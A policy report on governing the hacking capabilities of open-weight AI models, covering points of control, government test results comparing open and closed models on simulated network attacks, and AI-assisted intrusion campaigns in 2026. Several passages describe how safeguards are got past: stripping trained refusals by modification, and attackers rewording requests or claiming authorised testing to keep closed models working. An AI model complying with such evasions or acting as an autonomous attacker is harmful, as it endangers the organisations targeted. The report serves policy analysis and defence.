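# Governing the cyber capabilities of open-weight AI models: national controls and options for international coordination

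## Open-weight models and what it means to govern them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with enough hardware can download them, run the model and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and others can use the model only through a service the developer controls, such as a chat application. DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight, while Anthropic's Claude models are closed.

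Open weights have become a matter of security policy because the best AI models can now find flaws in software, write code that exploits them and carry an attack through a simulated network. The term "cyber capability" covers all of these abilities, whether used for attack or defense. Open-weight models have them too, at about the level of closed models released some months earlier. A developer can restrict a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can restrict a model whose weights have been published, and it is not obvious what a government can do instead.

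### What a developer gives up by publishing

A model's weights are numbers that a developer adjusts during training, using vast amounts of text and code, until the model's predictions improve. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of scientists. The finished weights are stored as files that cost almost nothing to copy, so anyone who downloads them gets the trained model without paying for the training.

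People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases omit the training data or the full code, so outsiders can adapt the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The difference matters little for security, because the weights alone are enough to run and modify a model.

The developer of a closed model guards against misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, watching for patterns of abuse, and banning accounts. Most of these safeguards operate in the service around the model, not in the weights. Someone who runs a private copy can leave out the filters, and the developer has no traffic to inspect or account to ban. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but anyone with a copy can modify the weights, and researchers have repeatedly shown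 that refusals do not reliably survive modification. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, found that the safeguards on two leading open models barely hindered the institute's testers.

Safeguards on closed models also fail. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) rates closed developers' ability to limit misuse as the highest available "but currently insufficient", and that of open-weight developers as "almost none". Researchers have stripped the safety training from a closed model through the customisation service its developer sold. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that doing this is far cheaper when the weights are public, and that it then cannot be undone. A closed developer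 can fix a known weakness for every user at once, whereas an open-weight developer can only publish a better version, which users may not install.

Open-weight and closed models differ most in whether a developer can withdraw them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. A developer can still take down the official copy of an open-weight model, which slows its spread and deters casual users. It can also release a safer successor to make the old model obsolete sooner, an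 idea that appears in the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. Neither step removes the copies people already have, so a developer cannot undo an open release, though it can open a closed model at any time.

### What openness is good for

For organisations with sensitive data, the most obvious benefit of open-weight models is private hosting. A hospital or ministry can run a model on its own machines without sending anything to the company that made it, and a firm investigating a break-in can avoid uploading the evidence. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists such defensive work among the benefits, since security teams can inspect a model, adapt it, and use it to look for flaws or respond to incidents without relying on a few closed providers. Some of its contributors work for Z.AI,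 a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, so they have an interest in the matter, though they are equally plain about the risks.

Open models are also cheap. The UK AI Security Institute compared the prices of closed and open models on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, compared with $6.12 for Z.AI's GLM-5.2. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and running a model privately may cost a different amount. Low prices help small companies look for weaknesses in their own systems, but they also help criminals look for weaknesses in other people's.

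Anyone can adapt an open-weight model to a purpose that its developer had no commercial reason to serve, such as a minority language, legal drafting or medical note-taking. Open weights also help researchers, because some safety research requires access to a model's internals, which a chat interface does not provide. The release of DeepSeek R1 let independent scientists study a model close to the best available at the time. When more people examine a model, it is more likely, though not certain, that someone will find a flaw.

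Open weights also give customers independence, because a supplier cannot change, withdraw or reprice a model that the customer already holds. For governments, this can matter more than cost. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives the example of gpt-oss, which a state can run on isolated, classified networks without negotiating a contract or usage policy. For poorer countries, open weights may be the only route to a capable model of their own. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of 39 countries that host public cloud regions, of which 30 offer the specialised chips that AI needs.

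Some of these benefits are smaller in practice than in theory. The largest open models need substantial computing power and skilled staff, so they help a bank before a village clinic. Tse and colleagues observe that the same barrier holds back amateur attackers, at least until someone better equipped passes on a modified version. Measurements of the economic value are scarce, so Özcan and colleagues infer it from studies of open science and open-source software.

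Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, goes further, arguing that restricting open weights can make the world less safe because people who lose lawful access turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unsupervised tools. There is suggestive evidence for this. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted chips in about eight months, and in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. These cases show that people evade bans on things that exist elsewhere, but they are weak evidence about an unpublished model, which cannot circulate informally unless someone steals its weights. The argument about dependence is harder to answer, because a country without data centres that loses access to open weights has to rent from a foreign company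 or go without.

One way to assess a release is by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. This comparison is fair to developers whose models offer attackers nothing new. However, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges, a series of releases that each add an acceptable amount of risk can add a great deal in total.

### Why hacking skill serves both sides

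A model that is good at finding security flaws is "dual-use" because it helps both the people who fix flaws and the people who exploit them. Suppose a dental practice lets patients look up appointments on its website, and changing one digit in the page's address brings up somebody else's record. A tester hired by the practice and a thief could find this flaw in exactly the same way, but the tester would report it so that the practice could fix it, while the thief would copy every record.

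Cyber capability is difficult to remove from a model without also making it less useful for defence, because fixing flaws requires the same ability to find them that attackers use. Developers have had some success in keeping dangerous biology out of models by filtering the training data, but Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can work where harmful and beneficial skills are as entangled as they are in computing.

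The wording of a request reveals little about its purpose, because a security tester and a thief may type the same sentence. They differ in who they are and what they do next. The developer of a closed model can learn some of this by verifying customers and monitoring their behaviour over time. Once the weights are public, the developer has no such information. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) adds that defenders already struggle to keep pace with new methods of attack. A patch protects only the machines on which it is installed, and an attacker needs just one unpatched machine.

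### Six points of control

Someone can prevent or limit misuse at six stages between the making of a chip and a break-in at a company.

The first thing governments can control is the supply of advanced chips, because very few firms make their production possible. According to the United Nations panel, single companies hold 80% or more of the world market at several steps: ASML in Europe for the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in East Asia for manufacturing, and NVIDIA in the United States for design. Governments with authority over these firms can decide who buys their products. They keep some of this power after a model's weights are published, since running a large model takes good hardware. But they can't control who buys chips that have already been sold, and smaller models run on ordinary consumer machines. DeepSeek produced R1 while American export restrictions were in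 force.

The developer chooses the training data, the size of the model and the behaviour to reward. Governments regulate training mostly through compute thresholds, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), above which a developer takes on extra duties. Information left out of the training data is also missing from the published model, which is why researchers put more hope in choosing that data than in safeguards added later. However, other people can train the model further or supply the missing information while using it.

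At release, the developer decides whether and when to publish the weights, and who gets access first. It can offer the model only through a hosted service, admit only vetted researchers, or widen access in steps. A government can require tests before publication or forbid it. Once the weights are published, no single decision can cover every copy.

Platforms such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope store weights for others to download, while cloud companies run models for paying customers. A platform can delete versions modified for crime or make users meet a condition before downloading a model. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers of a Swiss model chose the second option, and the system records that the user has agreed to an acceptable-use policy. It checks nothing afterwards. Tse and colleagues count distribution platforms and downstream deployers as the main means of control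 left after publication, but they also report that restrictions on an original model often disappear when somebody uploads a derivative.

Cloud companies can verify customers and keep records. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI during use and found that major providers already used the technology behind fifteen of them. None of the twenty was adequate against a capable state running the model itself, and all are less effective when people run models on their own hardware. Hosting controls therefore still have some effect after a model's weights are published, and they work best against users who need to rent computers.

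Developers control use through licences, and police and courts control it through criminal law. Licences are weak. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) covers 500 leading open models, of which 61.4% carry permissive licences that leave no legal room for limits on use. Limits that do exist can be hard to enforce. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. Criminal law is stronger because breaking into a computer is a crime whatever tool the intruder uses. De Gregorio warns that investigators will find it difficult to trace an attack to a particular open model. They may still be able to prosecute the attacker, but this difficulty makes it hard to hold a developer responsible. It is also unsettled who should be responsible for a model that a stranger has modified.

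The last point of control is the target's own defence, which is the responsibility of whoever runs the network, the companies that write its software and national cybersecurity agencies. Publishing a model's weights does not weaken this control, because attackers cannot exploit a repaired flaw whatever model they use, and defenders can use open-weight models to find flaws. However, the work falls on a huge number of owners, many of whom lack money or skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes procedures for responding to cyber incidents as relatively mature, but finds little evidence of how well most protective measures perform against AI. The United Nations panel expects the global South to suffer disproportionately from misuse because its means of protection are limited.

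### Governability and the speed of law

A capability is governable if identifiable actors can, at some point of control and in time, reduce the harm it does without causing unacceptable losses elsewhere. Because they only have to reduce the harm, not eliminate it, the fact that nobody can recall published weights does not by itself make cyber capability ungovernable. Losing the benefits of openness counts among the losses, so a rule that stopped a few attackers by depriving thousands of hospitals, laboratories and security teams of their tools might not meet this definition.

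Acting in time is the hardest requirement to meet. Legislatures consult, draft and vote, and agencies then write the detailed guidance. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and the code of practice that spells out its duties for general-purpose models followed in 2025. But the UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months.

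Changes in technology can also put models outside the reach of a rule already in force. Ansari found that the compute thresholds adopted or proposed in the European Union, the United States and Britain all concern training compute, and that none imposes a duty on running the model. But a developer can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each problem. Ansari writes that a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might then take only 10²⁴, which is below the European threshold of 10²⁵.

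The slowness reflects real uncertainty. Policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, acting may be too late, a problem the United Nations panel calls an "evidence dilemma". In 2024 the US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and advised the government to build its ability to monitor them and act later. Acting later can affect only the models that developers have not yet published, so waiting is riskier with open weights than with most technologies. Acting early also carries a risk, because a restriction based on a mistaken forecast takes useful tools from people who meant no harm.

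Four questions make it possible to test a law, an agreement or a company's decision against this definition.

1. Who must act? A measure needs a named ministry, company or network owner with the power to carry it out.
2. At which point of control? A rule about release can do nothing about weights that are already public, while a rule about hosting or defence still can.
3. How fast, compared with the capability lag? The lag is the time between the release of a closed model and that of an open one that performs comparably. The response time runs from the event that prompts a measure to the day it takes effect. If the response takes longer than the lag, the weights may be out before the rule applies.
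4. What happens if a major state or developer stays out? Weights cross borders freely, and for this reason scientists from several countries, in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), call the management of open-weight risks an "area of mutual interest". How much an absence matters depends on the point of control. A single developer that publishes a comparable model can undo the restraint of all the others, whereas a company that repairs its own network is safer whether or not its neighbours do the same.

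## How far open models trail closed ones at hacking

When a closed model gains a new hacking ability, governments and network owners have time to prepare before a comparable open-weight model appears. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured this gap during 2026 by comparing four open-weight models, all Chinese, with closed American ones. In most comparisons, the open models did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, but on some tests they were much further behind.

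### Short tasks and a simulated network

AISI published its first estimate in July 2026, after testing DeepSeek's V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June. It gave both models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program, working out what a piece of finished software does, or breaking encryption. Eighteen of the tasks suited a technical person who knows little about security, such as a data analyst. Another 25 called for one to three years' experience in the field, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. The models had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (A token is a fragment of text, often a short word, that a model reads or writes.)

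At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI repeated the comparison with its full suite of 96 tasks and a much larger token budget, each open model still matched the same closed ones. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

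AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, a cyber range that imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four zones. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the most capable models even at release.

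The published estimate of four to seven months therefore combines two measurements, four months from the short tasks and seven from the network. AISI puts less weight on the network result because it has fewer test networks than tasks. When a run stalls, AISI also can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and got the same result. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and combined the results of several hacking benchmarks into one score. The statistical method estimates task difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare models that were not all given the same tests. GLM-5.2's score was similar to that of Opus 4.6, again a lag of four months. GLM-5.2 was further behind overall. Across all subjects, including mathematics and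 science, CAISI rated it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

The open models were cheaper on whole network runs as well as on single tasks. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro also got less far, so the price difference overstates its advantage.

### Kimi K3 and the gap in writing exploits

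Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together and published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

They used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must write the most powerful exploit it can. It earns partial credit for 16 signs of progress, from early ones such as causing a crash to full control of the target.

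Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models, which the testers did not name, averaged 76.2%. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 did not achieve full control on any of the 41 tasks, while the American models did so on an average of 20.

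K3 did better on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had done that before, the best two in six and seven attempts out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" without help if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

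### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5

Three months later, in October 2026, Moonshot launched a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it published the weights in November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with substantially more post-training, the stage in which a developer refines an existing model, largely by having it practise tasks.

On 8 December AISI released a comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June 2026, on three new ranges with better security than The Last Ones. AISI calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Faisal (2026) gives the results for each range in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

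The easiest range, Doing Life, is a small company network that follows basic security guidance, with antivirus software on every machine and weak login methods switched off. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps. K3.1 Pro finished in three of ten attempts and reached step 20 on average, while Mythos 5 finished in two of ten and reached step 19 on average. In a harder version, the model starts outside the network with no password and a single vulnerable website to attack, and the machines inside have up-to-date patches. K3.1 Pro finished once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 did not finish, but it reached step 21 in its best attempt, and its average was similar to K3.1 Pro's.

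Neither model completed Zero Energy, the hardest range, in 12 attempts each. AISI had planted a weakness for the model to find on the other ranges, but not on this one. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed it in all 11 of the runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 of its runs, typically in about 15 hours and for $168. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, so its result somewhat overstates its ability. Even so, the best closed models were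 clearly ahead of K3.1 Pro by the time its weights came out.

Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, notes that AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5. An attacker would also pay for failed attempts. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, each break-in costs about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the harder version. Failed attempts could well cost more, since a stuck model may keep running until it uses up its allowance. These sums are still small compared with the wages of a skilled human intruder.

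K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to trick or modify it. GLM-5.2 had refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI sent it, but it never refused when CAISI had it work on writing exploits without stating a malicious purpose.

### Counting the months

The comparisons so far give the following lags.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
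|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI's 70 short tasks | V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI's combined hacking score | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| The Last Ones | V4-Pro | none (below Sonnet 4.5) | more than 7 months |
| Doing Life, both versions | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 months |

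The last figure depends on whether one counts to the launch of K3.1 Pro or to the release of its weights. Mythos 5 came out in June, and Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro four months later, in October. Faisal gives about four and a half months, presumably counting to the launch. The weights followed in November, five months after Mythos 5 by calendar month. Moonshot had promised them by 4 November. If it met that deadline, the gap was between four months and just over five, depending on the day in June that Mythos 5 came out.

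The launch date is better for comparing developers' skill, because the model could already do everything that AISI later measured. The date the weights were released matters more to a government, because until then Moonshot could still have restricted K3.1 Pro or decided not to publish its weights. For K3, the planned gap between launch and the release of the weights was 11 days.

The gap could also be measured from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on it in hacking benchmarks. If Mythos Preview would have done as well on the new ranges, K3.1 Pro was six months behind at launch and seven when its weights came out. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July. All of these figures are consistent with that, but they are too rough to show whether the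 gap has widened or narrowed by a month.

The same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when models improve faster. AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a human. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. At the slower rate, a closed model that is six to ten months ahead can handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long. At the faster rate, a lead of four to seven months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Open models are now fewer months behind, but by this measure the gap in ability may not have narrowed at all. Each month of delay now gives defenders less protection, because open models gain more capability by the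 end of it.

### Why the same model can look close on one test and far behind on another

V4-Pro was five months behind on short tasks and more than seven behind on The Last Ones. The second gap is larger partly because small weaknesses add up over a long attack. If a network attack has 32 steps and one failure ends the attempt, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete the attack about half the time, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete it about one time in five. The two models would look almost equal on a test of single steps. Real models can recover from mistakes, which weakens this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

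The later steps are also harder. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that they require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. K3 completed 17 steps on average, 60% as many as the leading American models, but because it missed more of the harder steps, it did well under 60% of the work those models did.

The size of the gap also depends on how a benchmark is scored. ExploitBench gives points for partial progress, so K3 earned about two-fifths as many points as the American models even though it completed no exploits and they completed 20. The number of complete exploits is a better measure of the immediate danger, because an attacker needs a complete exploit to break into a computer. Partial progress is more useful for estimating how soon a later version might succeed.

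K3 was 44 percentage points behind on ExploitBench. In CAISI's report earlier that month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed model from April, had scored 40.7%, only about eight points more than K3. That comparison is a little loose, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in that report and 24.4% in the joint test. K3 was very far behind the newest closed models because the best ones had improved so much in the three months since GPT-5.5. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score, according to Gooding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

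Models have different strengths, whether they are open or closed. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on CAISI's set of security puzzles, by 70.5% to 65.6%, but lost to it on ExploitBench, by 40.7% to 57.2%. The Decoder speculates that K3 may be weak at exploits because Moonshot trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's models, as an American official alleges, and Anthropic's filters keep advanced hacking out of those outputs. In the December results, K3.1 Pro equals Mythos 5 at moving through a network with known kinds of weakness. But AISI did not test K3.1 Pro on writing exploits, where K3 did worst, so it may still be well behind at that.

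### How far the results can be trusted

No security staff watched or defended any of the ranges, and nothing happened when a model set off an alarm, whereas in a real company an alarm might end the attack. The two Doing Life networks had planted weaknesses, and none of the three new ranges included cloud services, which most companies now use. The results therefore overstate what the models could do to a well-run organisation, and Martin quotes AISI as saying that neither Doing Life range "necessarily shows a model could compromise a well-defended network". The results are a better guide to the danger for small organisations with basic protection and nobody monitoring their networks at night.

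Testing without defenders distorts the measured lag less than the estimate of danger, because open and closed models faced the same undefended network. It could still distort the lag somewhat. For example, if newer closed models are better at avoiding detection, a range that doesn't penalize noisy attacks would hide that advantage.

The small number of attempts is a more serious problem for the comparison. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with a rate from about 3% to 56%. K3.1 Pro might therefore be clearly better or clearly worse than Mythos 5 on Doing Life, though the similar average number of steps makes a very large difference less likely. On Zero Energy, even 12 failures in 12 attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to about a quarter. But the two Astra models succeeded on every attempt, and that difference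 is far too large to be luck.

The tests may understate what the open models can do. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said that it had made no special effort to tune its setup to them and had probably underestimated them slightly. A determined attacker could spend weeks on such tuning. Token limits also lower results, for closed models as much as for open ones. AISI found that the performance of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was still rising when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and it doubled the limit for K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5.

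Testers used different safeguard settings for open and closed models in every round that compared the newest ones. They switched off the filters around the public versions of the closed models to see what those models could do at their best, but ran the open models more or less as released. CAISI left in place the refusals that developers train into the weights of both kinds of model, although anyone with a copy of GLM-5.2 can remove them. This mattered less because the open models did not refuse often. V4-Pro occasionally declined a task and usually complied when AISI asked again.

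The arrangement is reasonable for comparing ability but misleading for estimating what criminals can get hold of, because ordinary customers have never had Mythos 5 without its filters. Those filters can fail, but for people who could not get past them, K3.1 Pro was the first model of that strength they could use freely, so the lag of four or five months behind Mythos 5 does not apply to them.

### What to expect in 2027

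In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that its estimate did not show whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. K3.1 Pro's performance largely settled that question within five months. The NCSC now considers it "likely" that open-weight models will reach the closed frontier of late 2026 during 2027. AISI cites this forecast with its December results.

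OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open model that can break into a network like Zero Energy would appear between January and April 2027, and one comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June. The wait could be longer, mainly because Zero Energy requires finding a way into a network where nobody has left one, which no open model has yet done in these tests. But a longer wait can't be counted on, mainly because GPT-5.6 Sol could not do this either, and its successor did it every time.

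Governments will also have to test models faster if they want to use the results before the weights are published. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after Z.ai released the weights, and AISI's results for K3.1 Pro came out about five weeks after Moonshot's deadline for releasing that model's weights. The testers finished while the developer could still have changed its plans only with K3, four days before the weights were due. They did this by running a much smaller set of tests, with one exploit benchmark and one range.

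## Attacks in 2026 and shared defence among allies

Criminals and state-backed groups were using AI to break into real networks well before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Agencies in Britain and the United States warned of AI-assisted attacks that autumn but said little about which models the attackers used, so it is hard to tell how much open weights contributed. Open models also helped defenders that year, most visibly at the company Hugging Face, and allied governments tried forms of cooperation that do not depend on controlling the weights.

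### Which models the attackers used

Many of the autumn's attackers used what the agencies call an agentic offensive framework, which is software that directs a language model through the steps of a break-in. IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026) explains how the best-known one, ARTEX, works. A human operator chooses the target and objective and supervises the attack. A planning agent picks the next step, other agents run ordinary hacking tools, and every result goes into a shared record that the planner consults before choosing again. ARTEX is described as open-source because its code is, but the language model it uses may or may not have open weights.

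A Chinese developer published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026 as a tool for authorised security testing, and attackers began using it within weeks. By late September it was being used against South Korean financial institutions, and CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) reports that the intruders took data. The developer withdrew the code on 8 October, but by then other users had made more than 12,000 copies. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet up to 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count does not measure the number of attackers. It does show that withdrawing code achieves little once other people have copies, and the same problem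 applies to withdrawing a model's published weights.

On 24 November the NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, in a post called *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders access they could use later. The NCSC said that attacks had become cheap because frameworks were widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to a closed model without its developer's permission. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) gives no figure for either route, and the NCSC's wording doesn't show how the attacks divide between them. The split matters for policy because the closed model's developer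 can still find and close the accounts that a reseller depends on.

IntelFusions mentions that traces of ARTEX also turned up in attacks on Japanese companies in October. These traces identify the framework but not the model used with it, so they cannot show whether the attackers used open weights or resold access.

The FBI issued the American warning on 5 December, in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the American government's current term for AI.) It said attackers had used AI since at least October in campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. It published 102 internet addresses linked to the activity and described how to recognise it, for example by sudden bursts of traffic or the word "artex" in a file name. These details do not identify the models used.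 *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) points out that the FBI also named no group responsible and announced no arrests. America's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, said in the same week that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving these AI frameworks, but it gave no count and did not separate attempts from successful break-ins.

Private investigators have identified models used in a few attacks, mostly because the attackers were careless. In October, CrowdStrike found an exposed server belonging to a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda and recovered transcripts of the group's AI agents at work. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, mainly with DeepSeek and partly with a second model that CrowdStrike could not identify. *CrowdStrike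 Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lists the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries among the victims, but cites no government or victim confirming this.

This looks like the clearest case of an open-weight model being used in a major campaign, but it is unclear whether the group used DeepSeek's published weights or its paid hosted service. CrowdStrike's summary of *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) mentions DeepSeek "and another commercial LLM", which fits either. If the group used the hosted service, DeepSeek could in principle have cut it off, and publishing the weights made no difference.

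Other cases involve closed models. CrowdStrike also examined four groups that had left their servers open between May and August, and found that they mostly used versions of Anthropic's Claude, along with some of DeepSeek's open-weight models. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) lists health care organisations in Argentina and government bodies in Brazil and Colombia among the targets. The groups often got around the models' safeguards by claiming to run authorised security tests.

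Uren's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* reports that a lone hacker in Addis Ababa did the same. The hacker broke into at least 14 companies with two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, often giving them only vague instructions. The models flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time the hacker was able to continue by wording the request more mildly. Uren thinks a model small enough to run locally, such as the open-weight Qwen 3.6, could now do this work equally well.

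These cases show that attackers use both open and closed models, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often attackers use each. CrowdStrike's sample consists of groups that failed to secure their own servers, and more careful groups may have different habits. Some other evidence covers only closed models. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompts that the security company Cisco Talos collected from attackers' machines, but it covers cloud-based services, so an attacker running a private model would not appear in it. Open models are therefore probably undercounted, by an unknown amount. Counting attacks made with Claude would not measure resold access either, because an attacker can also open an ordinary account and lie about the purpose.

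### Old weaknesses at a new speed

The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools their agents ran gave them nothing a typical attacker did not already have. It said that following standard advice could have prevented "nearly everything" it had seen. The frameworks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later ones might be stealthier. Experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) likewise argue that familiar security measures can largely control the risk.

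Vapor Panda's results partly support them. The group planted malware at nine of its 200-odd targets, and its agents avoided machines running software that detects suspicious behaviour. But because the agents work on many targets at once, one operator can tolerate a low success rate. CrowdStrike expects hackers with little skill to become much more dangerous within a year (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*).

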